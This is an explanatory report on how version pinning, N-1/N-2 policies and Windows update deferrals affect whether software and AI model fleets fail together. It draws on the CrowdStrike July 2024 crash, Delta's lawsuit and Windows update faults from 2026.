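# Version pinning and customer-chosen update timing: how far they keep software and AI fleets from failing together

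## How staggered versions can keep copies from failing together

Most organisations depend on software that another company (the vendor) wrote and that thousands of other organisations also run. The vendor issues a new version every few weeks or months, and each running copy updates either automatically or when the person responsible for it gives permission. Suppliers of AI models work in much the same way, except that the model usually stays on the supplier's computers and customers send requests there. A *fleet* is all the running copies of one product or model, across all the organisations that use it.

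If every copy in a fleet runs the same version, they all have the same defects, and one defect can stop them all at once. Some vendors let customers choose when to adopt a new version. The fleet then runs a mix of old and new versions, and a defect found only in the newest version can affect only the copies that have updated. This is meant to produce *decorrelation*, a lower chance that copies fail at the same time from the same cause. Whether it does depends on the defect and on how much the old and new versions have in common.

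### Why identical copies fail together

A backup protects well against wear because two disk drives from the same factory seldom break within the same hour, so one can take over when the other fails. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake is present in every copy from the day of release, so every copy that receives the same input produces the same error.

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 lost both of its inertial reference systems to the same software error. These units measure the rocket's attitude and movement, and one was in charge while the other was on standby. Both had the same hardware and ran the same software. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded a limit in that software, and the standby unit stopped working. The active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later,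 according to Universität Bielefeld's extracts from the official inquiry. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the shutdowns to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. A backup is a sensible answer to those, but here the hardware of both units was working and they shared a design error.

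Security researchers call a population of identical machines a *monoculture*. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, recalled the Irish potato famine of 1845–49, when one disease destroyed the single variety of potato the country had planted. An advantage of uniformity is that whoever looks after the machines has only one set of risks to learn. Geer (2005), in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, argued that the only two options are to embrace monoculture for consistent risk management or to avoid it for survival.

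Staggered versions don't fit neatly into either of Geer's two courses, because the copies are the same product from the same vendor and differ only in age. Archivists have relied on even this limited variety. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* reported in 2005 that the British Library expected the replicas of its digital collection to be running different versions of their management software at any one time.

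Variety can also do harm if some of the variants are insecure. In the simulations in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021), diversity did not always make a network safer, and the outcome depended largely on how secure the implementations were. The variants in a staggered fleet are old releases, and some have security holes that the vendor has since fixed.

### Who decides when a copy changes version

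An operator's *lag* is the time between a version's release and the operator's adoption of it. Operators create lag in several ways. *Version pinning* keeps a system on one named version until the operator changes it. An *N-minus-one* (N-1) policy keeps a system one release behind the latest, and an N-2 policy keeps it two behind, so under either policy the system still updates each time the vendor issues a new release. A *deferral* is a setting that delays an update's installation by a fixed number of days after its release.

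Customers of AI providers pin a model by calling a *snapshot*, a fixed version with its own identifier. An *alias* is a model name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time, so customers who use an alias leave the timing of updates to the provider. Even a pinned snapshot lasts only until its *retirement*, the date after which the provider no longer serves the model and requests to it fail. The *notice period* is the time between the announcement of a retirement and the retirement itself.

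Customer-chosen timing differs from a vendor's staged rollout, in which the vendor sends a new version to a small group of machines, watches them for trouble and then sends it to more. The vendor picks the order and can halt or reverse the rollout, but the stages are often short, and by the end every copy runs the same version. When customers choose the timing, copies can run different versions for months, though nobody ensures that customers will choose differently. The security company CrowdStrike adopted both methods after one of its updates crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists as separate remedies deployment in successive rings, with a period of observation after each, and customer control over where and when updates arrive.

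### Three kinds of fault

An installation fault appears as soon as a copy adopts the new version. For example, the machine may fail to restart, or a program that worked yesterday may no longer open. AI models have a less obvious equivalent, because a new model may score better overall than the old one and still get some test items wrong that the old one got right. Each such item is called a *negative flip*, and customers whose work depends on similar items are affected from the first request after the switch. Both kinds of problem tend to show early, so the operators who adopt first in effect test the version for everyone else.

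A dormant fault does no damage until an outside event triggers it, such as a particular date or an unusual network message. The *dormant period* is the time between the fault's release and the first such event. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page on which Google's customer Ventrata reprinted Google's own report, describes a fault with a dormant period of 14 days. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control, the program that checks each request to its cloud services against quotas and policies, and installed the new code region by region. The rollout went smoothly because the defective code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and none came. On 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields went into the tables that Service Control reads. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region.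 The gradual installation offered no protection because every region had the defective code by then. Google wrote that it would have caught the problem in testing if it had put the feature behind a flag, a switch that lets engineers turn a feature on gradually after installing the code.

Other faults arrive through a *content channel*, a route by which a vendor changes a product's behaviour without changing its version. These channels carry detection rules for security software, configuration files, and the system prompts (standing instructions) that a provider gives to an AI model. Pinning the version does not pin this content, so unless the vendor offers a separate control, the same new rule can reach a year-old copy and a new one within the same minute.

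These kinds overlap in practice. Google's blank fields arrived through a content channel and triggered a dormant fault in the code, and the CrowdStrike crash happened the same way. Google's remedies therefore covered both data and code. The company committed to rolling out globally replicated data in increments, with enough time to detect problems along the way.

### The lag rule

Let F(t) be the share of the fleet whose lag is at most t days. F starts at the share that updates on release day and reaches 1 when the last operator has updated.

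Suppose a new version has an installation fault and the vendor withdraws the version D days after release. Every copy with a lag of D days or less has installed it by then, and the rest never will, so the fault hits at most F(D) of the fleet. It may hit less, because some machines may lack the hardware or settings that trigger it.

Now suppose the version has a dormant fault that no earlier version had, with a dormant period of a days. When the event comes, copies with a lag of a days or less are running the faulty version, and the others are still running an older version without the fault. The event therefore hits a share F(a) of the copies, assuming that it reaches every copy and that the vendor has not repaired the fault first.

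Suppose 50% of a fleet's copies have no lag, 30% have a lag of 30 days and 20% have a lag of 60 days. F is then 0.5 until day 30, 0.8 from day 30 until day 60, and 1 from day 60.

| Fault | Share of the fleet hit |
|---|---|
| Installation fault, withdrawn after 2 days | 50% |
| Installation fault, withdrawn after 30 days | 80% |
| New dormant fault, set off after 14 days | 50% |
| New dormant fault, set off after 45 days | 80% |
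| New dormant fault, set off after 142 days | 100% |
| Fault that every version in use contains | 100% |
| Faulty content that reaches and breaks every version at once | 100% |

The fleet is hypothetical, but the 142-day dormant period comes from the CrowdStrike crash of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike had released the program version containing the fault on 28 February (CrowdStrike, 2024). An operator who waits two months to update avoids the installation fault in the table's first row but gains nothing against a fault that lies dormant for 142 days. Lag helps against a dormant fault only if the lag is longer than the dormant period, which nobody knows in advance.

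An *inherited fault* is present in both an older and a newer version. Even delaying an update indefinitely may not help, because the slow adopters have the fault too. For example, Ariane 5's reference systems ran practically the same software that had worked well on Ariane 4. If the engineers had put the Ariane 4 release on the standby unit for variety, that unit would very probably have failed as well.

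The available figures for D in practice are old. In *RE: Microsoft and Security*, a 2004 message to a security mailing list, Adam Shostack summarized an earlier study of security patches that he had worked on. According to the study, vendors eventually replaced about one patch in six, mostly within about 30 days. If that still held, a one-month lag would spare an operator most of the bad patches.

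Waiting 30 days to install an update can protect an operator from a fault only if other operators install it first. If every operator waited 30 days, F, the share of the fleet on the new version, would jump from 0 to 1 on day 30. The fleet would be as uniform as if nobody had waited, so a fault could still hit every copy at once. There would also be no early adopters to discover the fault, so the vendor's own testing would be the only source of warning before the whole fleet updated.

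Lag also leaves part of the fleet open to attack, and the same curve measures how much. When a new version closes a security hole, a share 1 − F(t) of the fleet is still exposed t days later. In the example fleet, that share is half on day 7. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002), the study Shostack was summing up, weighs this danger against that of a bad patch. The expected cost of a bad patch falls with each day of waiting, as other people find the bugs and the vendor fixes them, while the expected cost of a break-in rises. Theaim is to patch on the day the two curves cross. This advice is for a single operator and takes no account of the rest of the fleet. Operators with similar costs who followed it would update on similar dates, which would make them more likely to fail together.

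### How much a mixture of versions evens out failures

The lag rule describes how one fault moves through the fleet. We can compare whole fleets over many possible faults with the arithmetic investors use when spreading money across several assets.

Let s_i be the share of the fleet that runs version i, so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose that in any given period each version fails with probability p, and that when a version fails, all its copies fail. Let r be the correlation between the failures of any two versions: at r = 1 they always fail together, and at r = 0 the failure of one is no guide to the failure of the other. The share of the fleet that fails in a period then has the average p, however many versions there are. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, measures how far failures come in large lumps:

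Var = p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r) × Σ s_i²]

The general formula for a portfolio's variance, as in *Portfolios with N Risky Assets*, has one term for each asset and one for each pair of assets. Here each version contributes s_i² × p(1 − p), and each ordered pair of different versions contributes s_i × s_j × r × p(1 − p). Because the shares sum to 1, the products s_i × s_j over those pairs sum to 1 − Σ s_i². Collecting the terms gives the bracket above.

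With a single version the bracket is 1. With four versions in equal use, Σ s_i² is 4 × (1/4)², or 0.25, so the bracket is 0.85 when r = 0.8 and 0.40 when r = 0.2. Lecture notes from Wharton, the business school, make the same point for two uncorrelated assets, where splitting lowers the risk because the squares of the weights sum to less than one. But the bracket can never fall below r. At r = 0.8, even a hundred versions in equal use would lower it only to 0.802, so an operator who wants failures to be less correlated gains far more from versions that share fewer faults than from more versions.

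Splitting a fleet evenly between two versions can make total failure rarer, but it adds periods in which half the fleet is down. Suppose each version fails in p = 1% of periods, taking down every copy that runs it, and r is the correlation between the two versions' failures. A fleet on one version fails completely in 1% of periods. A split fleet fails completely in p² + r × p(1 − p) of periods, which is about 0.80% at r = 0.8 and about 0.21% at r = 0.2. Half the fleet is down in about 0.40% of periods at r = 0.8 and 1.58% at r = 0.2. The average share of failed copies is 1% in every case.

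These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any real product. An old release with known security holes does not have the same p as a new one. Using a single r also hides differences between faults, since r may be low for a bad installer but is close to 1 for a bad rule sent to every version. Measuring r is hard too. For AI models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found substantial correlation between the errors of different models, but *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) showed that the estimated correlation can almost disappear under a different baseline for independence.

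Staggering may also spread failures over time without reducing their total. If nobody withdraws the faulty installer in the example fleet, it hits 50% of copies on the day of release, 30% a month later and 20% a month after that. The spread still helps because repair crews are less stretched and customers of a failed service can switch to one that is still running. The total falls only if somebody notices the fault in the first group and acts before the next group updates.

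## CrowdStrike's N-minus-one policies and the crash of July 2024

CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Customers could already choose to run older versions of the company's software, and many organisations would have expected this to protect them from a bad update. It protected only machines running a version from before the end of February.

CrowdStrike's Falcon *sensor* is a program that runs on each of a customer's computers and watches for signs of an attack. On Windows it includes a kernel driver, which runs in the core of the operating system and can observe new processes and changes to files there. The driver loads early during start-up so that it can catch malware that also starts early. Unlike an error in an ordinary program, which normally stops only that program, an error in a kernel driver can crash the whole computer.

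### How the sensor policies work

An administrator can set each part of a company's fleet to run sensor version N (the latest release), N-1 or N-2, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A hospital could run N on a few office machines and N-2 on the computers in its operating theatres. Before a release becomes N, CrowdStrike tests it automatically and manually, runs it on its own computers and sends it to early adopters.

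Mount Holyoke College uses Falcon. According to its support page *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates* (2025), CrowdStrike issues about ten releases a year. It skips June and December, when it updates a separate long-term track that it supports for 12 months. The default policy for hosts (the computers that run the sensor) is N-1.

At ten releases a year, a new one comes out about every five weeks on average. An N-1 host adopts each release when the next one appears, so it runs about five weeks behind. An N-2 host runs about ten weeks behind.

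Early adopters can get a new build three to five days before it becomes N, and Mount Holyoke suggests that a customer could try it on a test group. The college adds that this is "less critical" if the customer has most of its hosts on N-1. That is sensible for one college, but the default setting gives every customer the same reason to leave testing to others.

CrowdStrike recommends that customers go no further back than N-2, and Mount Holyoke links this advice to coverage under CrowdStrike's breach warranty. The warranty pays certain costs of a breach for customers of the Falcon Complete service, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* section of CrowdStrike's annual report filed in March 2026.

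Old sensors can also have security holes. In October 2025 CrowdStrike disclosed two vulnerabilities in Windows sensors up to version 7.28. Expert Insights' *CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor Vulnerabilities Let Attackers Disrupt Windows Hosts* reported that the company fixed them in 7.29 and issued separate repairs for 7.24 to 7.28, and for 7.16 on some very old Windows systems. A customer running 7.23 on an ordinary Windows machine had to upgrade to get the fix. The advice to stay within N-2 is therefore reasonable as a defence against attackers, but it limits a customer's lag to little more than ten weeks.

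### The second route for updates

The sensor policies govern only part of what CrowdStrike sends its customers. A sensor release contains program code, AI detection models and *Template Types*, each of which defines the fields that the sensor can examine for one kind of activity on the computer. CrowdStrike's engineers later write *Template Instances*, which are rules that give those fields values or patterns to match. They send the rules out in data files called *Channel Files*, which the sensor's Content Interpreter reads.

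Suppose a Template Type covers connections between programs and has a field for the connection's name. If attackers start using a tool that always opens a connection with a certain name, an engineer can write a rule that flags that name. The customer's sensor can then detect the tool without a version change. CrowdStrike calls these rules Rapid Response Content and sends them through a content channel, much as Microsoft sends antivirus definitions to Windows machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company updates Channel Files several times a day.

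The separate route exists so that new detection rules reach customers quickly. The July update targeted *named pipes*, a Windows mechanism through which programs exchange data, because CrowdStrike had newly observed attack tools using them to communicate. The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering* mentions that some security researchers connected the update with a new version, released days earlier, of Cobalt Strike, a framework that attackers often use. Waiting five weeks for such a rule would leave a customer without it while attackers were already using the technique it detects.

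But CrowdStrike checked the rules much less thoroughly than it checked the sensor. It did not try them on early adopters first. It relied on a program called the Content Validator to inspect each new rule, and on the fact that earlier rules of the same type had worked. CrowdStrike also puts every new Windows sensor through Microsoft's certification tests, but with the Channel Files current at the time, so the tests can't cover a file written months later.

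### From the February release to the July crash

CrowdStrike released sensor 7.11 on 28 February 2024 with a new Template Type for named pipes and similar mechanisms. The type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor code that passed data to the Content Interpreter supplied only 20 values.

The company's tests missed the mismatch because every test rule, including those in the fixed set of 12 automated test cases, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the Interpreter never had to look up the missing value.

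The problem did not show up in real use either. On 5 March CrowdStrike ran a stress test and released the first rule of the new type, and it released three more between 8 and 24 April. None of the four used the 21st field, and all worked as intended. CrowdStrike later gave these successful releases as one of its reasons for trusting the next one, in July.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a new version of Channel File 291, the file that carries rules of this type. The file contained two new rules, one of which specified something other than a wildcard in the 21st field. The Content Validator had passed the rule because it worked from the same definition and assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values. The crash then happened as follows:

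1. The sensor saved the new file to disk and loaded the rules.
2. Windows notified the sensor of some activity involving named pipes or a similar mechanism, which is routine on a working computer.
3. The Content Interpreter compared the activity with the new rules and tried to fetch the 21st value from a list of 20.
4. It read the piece of memory just past the end of the list, an error known as an *out-of-bounds read*, and treated the contents as the address of another value.
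5. The address did not point to valid memory. The error happened inside a kernel driver that had no means of recovering from it, so Windows stopped with a blue screen.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after sending it. The file did not affect Mac or Linux machines, or Windows machines that were offline for all of those 78 minutes. The withdrawal came too late for the 8.5 million machines that had crashed, and many of them could not restart properly because the faulty file was already on their disks and the driver loaded early in each startup. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, CrowdStrike counted about 99% as many Windows sensors online as before the update.

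### Why N-1 and N-2 gave no protection

The N-1 and N-2 settings had no effect on Channel Files. A host on N-2 ran an older sensor than a host on N, but both received the same rules at the same time. CrowdStrike wrote after the crash that customers have "complete control over the deployment of the sensor". That was accurate, but the company deployed a Channel File on 19 July, not a new sensor.

The new file did damage only where the sensor already contained the faulty code, so an older sensor could still have protected a host. Sensors older than 7.11 lacked the new Template Type and kept running. Hosts on N-1 and N-2 were exposed because the faulty code was 142 days old by then, and later releases also contained it. CrowdStrike had to prepare a fix for every Windows sensor version from 7.11 upwards.

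CrowdStrike's two reviews do not identify which releases were N, N-1 and N-2 on the day of the crash, but the pace of releases suggests that N-2 was probably 7.11 or newer. N-2 would have been older only if CrowdStrike had issued at most one new version in the 142 days after 7.11. At ten releases a year, it would have issued three.

Counting version numbers gives a slightly faster estimate of the pace. Sensor 7.29 was the latest for Windows in October 2025, according to Expert Insights, so if CrowdStrike skipped no numbers, it issued 18 versions in the 19 months or so after 7.11. At that rate, four new versions would have come out by 19 July 2024, and N-2 would have been 7.13. By either estimate, the faulty code was in all three releases that customers could select with an N, N-1 or N-2 policy.

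The policies would have worked better if the faulty rule had come sooner. The table shows estimates of how far the faulty code had spread by each delivery date, assuming a new release every 36 or 37 days.

| Date in 2024 | Age of sensor 7.11 | What CrowdStrike sent | Policies under which hosts probably had the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | 6 days | First rule, harmless | N |
| 8 April | 40 days | First of three more harmless rules | N and N-1 |
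| 24 April | 56 days | Last of those three rules | N and N-1 |
| 19 July | 142 days | Rule that used the 21st field | N, N-1 and N-2 |

If the rule of 5 March had used the 21st field, hosts on N would have crashed while those on N-1 and N-2 kept working, even though all of them received the same file. By mid-May, on this estimate, N-2 hosts also had the faulty code, so the choice of policy no longer affected which hosts would crash. This follows from the lag rule, since N-2 hosts lagged by ten weeks and the fault lay dormant for twenty.

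To avoid the crash on 19 July, a host would have needed a sensor four or five releases old, much older than CrowdStrike advised. The long-term track might also have protected some hosts. If it followed the same calendar in 2024 as Mount Holyoke later described, hosts still on the December 2023 release would have been safe, and hosts that had moved to the June release would probably have crashed. Operators could not have known in June that the older release was safer.

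A far shorter delay would have been enough if it had applied to content. Any host that received Channel Files more than 78 minutes after their release would have avoided the faulty one, whatever its sensor version.

### What customers can delay now

CrowdStrike first fixed the fault itself. On 25 July 2024 it added a check that stops the Content Interpreter from reading past the end of the list. Two days later it began using a tool that counts the fields whenever it builds a sensor. It also started testing every field of every Template Type with something other than a wildcard. CrowdStrike concluded that the Channel File 291 scenario was "now incapable of recurring". That is probably right, but it does not rule out a different mistake in a different file.

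CrowdStrike sent the repair as a hotfix for each affected version, so a host on N-2 could get it without moving to N. This lets customers repair a fault while keeping their hosts on different releases, but only after somebody has found the fault.

The staged releases and customer controls that CrowdStrike introduced for its rules matter more for decorrelation. CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a reference page for administrators who manage Falcon through code, describes the present settings. An administrator creates a policy for one or more groups of hosts and assigns each category of content to a ring:

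- Hosts in the early access ring receive new content first.
- Hosts in the general availability ring receive it when CrowdStrike releases it widely, or after a further delay of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 24, 48 or 72 hours.
- Hosts in the pause ring receive no new content in that category.

Administrators can also pin a category to a particular content version, which stops it from updating automatically. *Content Update Policies*, CrowdStrike's developer documentation, lists commands to set and remove a pin and to override a policy by pausing, reverting or allowing content. Reverting would do little for a computer that crashes before it can connect to CrowdStrike, so delaying content is the more useful protection against another crash like the one in July 2024.

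Content falls into four categories: sensor operations, system critical, vulnerability management and rapid response. Administrators can pause any of them except system critical. The reference page still lists pinning as an option for system critical content, which is odd because a pin would seem to have much the same effect as a pause.

CrowdStrike's documentation doesn't make clear which category would carry a file like 291 today. The company classed the file as Rapid Response Content in 2024, but it now describes its rapid response category as content for allow and block lists, and File 291 held rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. Such rules may now belong to sensor operations or to system critical. If they belong to system critical, a customer could delay them but not pause them.

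If the July crash were repeated exactly, the category would hardly matter, because the delay of up to 72 hours is available in all four. A two-hour delay would have outlasted the 78 minutes CrowdStrike took to withdraw the file. A one-hour delay would have been too short, because the file would have started arriving 18 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it.

These figures assume that CrowdStrike would have reacted as quickly if fewer machines had crashed at first. In 2024 millions of computers failed within about an hour, which nobody could have overlooked. A few thousand failures in an early ring might take longer to notice and explain, although the company now gathers data from each ring before moving to the next. A customer with hosts that must not fail would be wise to choose a delay of more than two hours.

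The category matters more for a customer who wants different delays for different content. One of CrowdStrike's sample policies on the reference page, labeled conservative and recommended for critical systems, delays sensor operations content by 72 hours, system critical content by 48 and vulnerability management content by 24, but does not delay rapid response content. If a file like 291 belonged to rapid response, hosts under this policy would receive it as soon as the general ring opened, with no protection from the policy beyond CrowdStrike's own earlier stages.

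Even the longest delay, three days, is short compared with the lags of the sensor policies. It is long enough to expose a rule that crashes machines at the next routine event, as the July rule did, but it doesn't protect against a rule that does harm only when a rarer event occurs a week later, unless the customer has paused or pinned the category. During a long pause, the host gets no new detections, and CrowdStrike wrote the July rule to catch a technique that attackers were already using.

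### Delta's lawsuit

Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights because of the crash, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta was by far the hardest-hit US airline. In October 2024 it sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court, claiming more than $500 million in out-of-pocket losses.

Delta alleges that CrowdStrike installed the July update "contrary to Delta's election not to receive automatic updates" (judge's ruling, quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). Delta argues that this was unauthorised access to its computers and therefore a computer trespass. The airline also accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence for releasing the update without proper testing or a staged rollout.

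CrowdStrike replied that its subscription agreement with Delta allowed it to access and update Delta's systems, as ch-aviation's *US court allows Delta to pursue lawsuit over cyber outage* reported. If Delta's choice was a sensor update policy, it would have stopped new sensor versions but not Channel Files, which is the gap that the crash exposed. The court would then have to decide whether a customer who declined new sensor versions had still agreed to receive Channel Files. Delta also alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny.

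On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed the trespass and gross negligence claims to proceed. The judge found that Delta had "sufficiently alleged" that CrowdStrike knowingly accessed Delta's computers without authorisation. At this early stage a court generally takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the ruling did not settle what Delta had chosen in its settings or what the contract allowed. The judge dismissed the part of the fraud claim that relied on statements from before 30 June 2022, when the companies made their agreement.

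Delta and CrowdStrike also dispute the amount at stake. Michael Carlinsky, a lawyer for CrowdStrike, told CRN that the companies' contract would cap any remaining liability "in the single-digit-millions of dollars". The contract, signed in 2022, limits what either company can owe the other and excludes indirect and consequential damages. The judge was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for recovering more than the contract allows. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of their help.

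If the cap holds, Delta will bear nearly all of its own losses, and other customers with similar contracts would be in the same position. A vendor in that situation has less financial reason than its customers to want slower updates. CrowdStrike still recorded about $178 million in crash-related expenses, after insurance, over the two financial years to January 2026. Airline passengers also sued the company over delayed and cancelled flights. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and they appealed.

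Delta's case has moved slowly since the ruling. CrowdStrike said in its March 2026 annual report that the case was still in discovery, when the two sides collect evidence from each other before any trial.

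## Update deferral on company Windows machines

A company's Windows administrator can delay two kinds of update by a set number of days, whereas CrowdStrike's sensor policies set the delay as a number of releases. A *feature update* is a new version of Windows, released about once a year and labeled by date, such as 24H2 for the second half of 2024. A *quality update* is a package of security fixes and other repairs that Microsoft usually publishes on the second Tuesday of the month. Quality updates are cumulative, so each one also contains the fixes from earlier months.

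### Deferrals, pauses and deadlines

Administrators can defer a feature update for up to 365 days after release and a quality update for up to 30, according to Microsoft's *Configure Windows Update client policies*. They can also pause either kind of update for up to 35 days. When the pause ends, the machine checks for updates, and the administrator can then pause updates again. In 2026, Microsoft announced in *Your Windows update experience just got updated* that ordinary users could extend a 35-day pause as often as they liked.

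An administrator can delay a feature update for more than a year by setting a *target version*, which pins the machine to the named release until Microsoft stops supporting it. The pinned machine still gets monthly fixes, according to Microsoft's overview of Intune, its service for managing company devices.

A deferral sets the day Windows first offers an update, but users can still postpone the restart that completes it. Administrators can therefore add a deadline of 2 to 30 days and a grace period of up to 7 more days before Windows forces the restart. According to Microsoft's *Update rings policy settings*, the deadline countdown starts when the machine finds the update, so it starts late on a laptop that has been switched off for two weeks. In one Microsoft example, a 7-day deferral and a 2-day deadline lead to an offer on day 7 and a forced restart on day 9.

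With all three settings at their maximum, a machine could run 67 days behind a monthly release. In 2024, Microsoft's *Customize Windows Update settings* limited customers of Windows Autopatch, which manages updates on a company's behalf, to 14 days for deferral and deadline combined.

### Three rings and a fault found on day four

Microsoft advises administrators to group machines with similar deferrals into *update rings*, so that a few machines can reveal a problem before the rest install the update. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines in three rings, each with a two-day deadline, and Microsoft releases a faulty quality update on a Tuesday.

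| Ring | Machines | Deferral | Windows offers the update | Windows forces the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 50 | None | Tuesday, day 0 | Thursday, day 2 |
| Office | 250 | 3 days | Friday, day 3 | Sunday, day 5 |
| Main | 700 | 7 days | Tuesday, day 7 | Thursday, day 9 |

Someone discovers the fault on day four, a Saturday. By then all the test machines and some of the office machines have installed the update, so the fault has hit at most 300 of the company's 1,000 machines. The administrator can protect the other 700 by pausing the update before Tuesday, though a company without weekend staff has only Monday to do it. Pausing doesn't help machines that already have the update. Microsoft's *MC1465692* (2026), a notice about new Autopatch controls, says the same about pausing a release in Autopatch.

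If nobody pauses the update, the main ring installs it on day seven, even if Microsoft has published a fix by then. The seven-day deferral also applies to the fix, counting from the fix's own release date. If Microsoft releases the fix on day six, the main ring is not due to get it until day 13. Its 700 machines would then have the faulty update for six days before getting the fix, as the test machines did a week earlier.

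A fixed deferral therefore delays faulty updates but still installs them, unless Microsoft withdraws them or an administrator steps in. The administrator could pause the main ring until day 13, when the fixed package is old enough to pass the deferral, or send the fix out manually sooner. The main benefit of a deferral is that it gives someone time to make that decision.

### Two faulty updates in 2026

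In January 2026, a week's deferral protected companies from a faulty Windows update if they used the time to install a corrected one. Microsoft released the monthly update on 13 January and opened an incident the next day because some users could no longer sign in to remote desktops through the Windows App. It published a corrected package on 17 January. Microsoft's *Windows Server 2025 known issues and notifications* recommended that organisations that used the affected programs and had not yet deployed the January update install the corrected package instead. Companies with a seven-day deferral had until 20 January to do this and avoid the sign-in fault, but an administrator had to fetch the package from Microsoft's online catalogue.

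Even with the corrected package, some programs could freeze while opening or saving files in cloud storage such as OneDrive or Dropbox. This could happen after any update released on or after 13 January. Microsoft opened an incident for the fault late on 20 January and released a fix on 24 January. The company with a seven-day deferral would probably have been installing the corrected package when Microsoft opened the incident. To avoid both faults, an administrator had to wait 11 days and then choose the newest package.

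The update of 8 September 2026 had more faults, and Microsoft took longer to deal with some of them. Microsoft's *September 8, 2026—KB5124008 (OS Builds 26200.9445 and 26100.9445)* (2026) records when each one joined the list of known issues:

- On 11 September (day 3), Microsoft added a fault that made shared folders unavailable in some Linux virtual machines. Its emergency update of 14 September fixed this.
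- On 12 September (day 4), it added a fault that could make Remote Desktop Services stop responding, and another that silenced some USB audio devices. The emergency update fixed the first of these and part of the second.
- On 19 September (day 11), it added a fault in File History, a backup program. An update of 22 September fixed it.

As in the example of the three rings, the Remote Desktop fault came to light on day four and had a fix on day six. A company that set its main ring to seven days had the fix one day before the faulty update was due. The emergency update was cumulative, so a machine could install it without installing the original first. Waiting also delayed the September release's security updates, which numbered 974 by Harper's (2026) count in *Microsoft Issues Emergency Windows Fix After Patch Tuesday Chaos*.

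Microsoft took longer than the maximum 30-day deferral to fix another fault in the September update. Some users saw a black screen after signing in, mostly on virtual desktops in Microsoft's cloud. The fault first appeared in an optional preview update in August and carried over into the September update, and Microsoft did not fix it until 13 October. A machine with no deferral could have had the fault from 8 September to 13 October. A machine with a 30-day deferral and no intervention could have had it for just as long, from 8 October to 12 November. The deferral would still have kept the two machines from failing together to some extent, since only the machine without it was exposed for the first 30 days.

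### Everyone counts from the same Tuesday

Rings separate failures within a company better than between companies. The countdown starts on the same date for everyone, so two organisations with the same deferral become due for the update on the same day. Microsoft's *Windows Update for Business Rings* makes identical settings more likely by offering a template of five rings with quality update deferrals of 0, 2, 4, 7 and 10 days, the last for critical devices. If a hospital and the local ambulance service both copied it, their most important machines would be due for each monthly update on the same Friday. A fault that nobody had noticed in the ten days after release could then disable both.

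Organisations would do much better if they chose at random among the 31 possible deferrals, from 0 to 30 days, because only about 3% of them would become due on any one day. It is hard to tell how far real companies are from this, because Microsoft does not publish how many machines use each setting. The curve F for Windows, the share of machines that have updated by a given day, is therefore unknown outside Microsoft.

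Some of the delay before an update takes effect is unplanned and comes from slow restarts. Restarts delay security updates by about three to five days in many companies, according to Petri's *Microsoft to Enable Hotpatch Security Updates by Default in Windows Autopatch*. A *hotpatch* takes effect without a restart, and Microsoft expects it to let organisations bring 90% of their machines up to date in about half the time. It became the default in May 2026 for eligible machines with no quality update policy of their own. Existing rings and deferrals still apply, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft flips Windows Autopatch to default hotpatch security updates*. On machines without them, hotpatching closes security holes sooner but also removes a few days in which a faulty update could have been noticed on some machines before it took effect on the rest.

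Drivers, firmware and the .NET software library used to update at different times of the month. In late July 2026, Windows began holding those updates and installing them with the monthly security update, according to Microsoft's *One restart a month for Windows updates* (2026). Users are interrupted less often, but a bad driver and a bad security fix can now arrive in the same restart, and it may take longer to work out which one broke the machine.

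The 30-day limit also keeps the number of versions small. Monthly updates come out 28 or 35 days apart, so machines that install as soon as their deferral allows are nearly all on one of two monthly packages. Even with the fleet split equally between the two, if their failures have a correlation of 0.8, the variance formula gives 90% of the variance of a single-package fleet. The 0.8 is illustrative, but a high correlation is plausible because each cumulative update builds on the one before.

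Staying on an older feature version gives limited protection against a bad monthly update, because pinned machines still receive the monthly fixes. Microsoft issued the September 2026 package for both 24H2 and 25H2, with the same list of known issues. The cloud-storage fault of January 2026 affected versions from Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2019 to Windows 11 25H2, as well as four releases of Windows Server. A company that had pinned its machines to a version several years old could therefore get the new fault in the same week as everyone else.

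### Updates that got past the settings

Deferral covers only the updates that Microsoft classifies as feature or quality updates. Windows also receives updates by other routes, including a content channel for Microsoft Defender, its built-in security software. Windows installs this channel's detection data, which Microsoft calls *security intelligence*, as soon as it is available. Eighteen months before the CrowdStrike crash, bad Defender content caused a milder version of the same problem.

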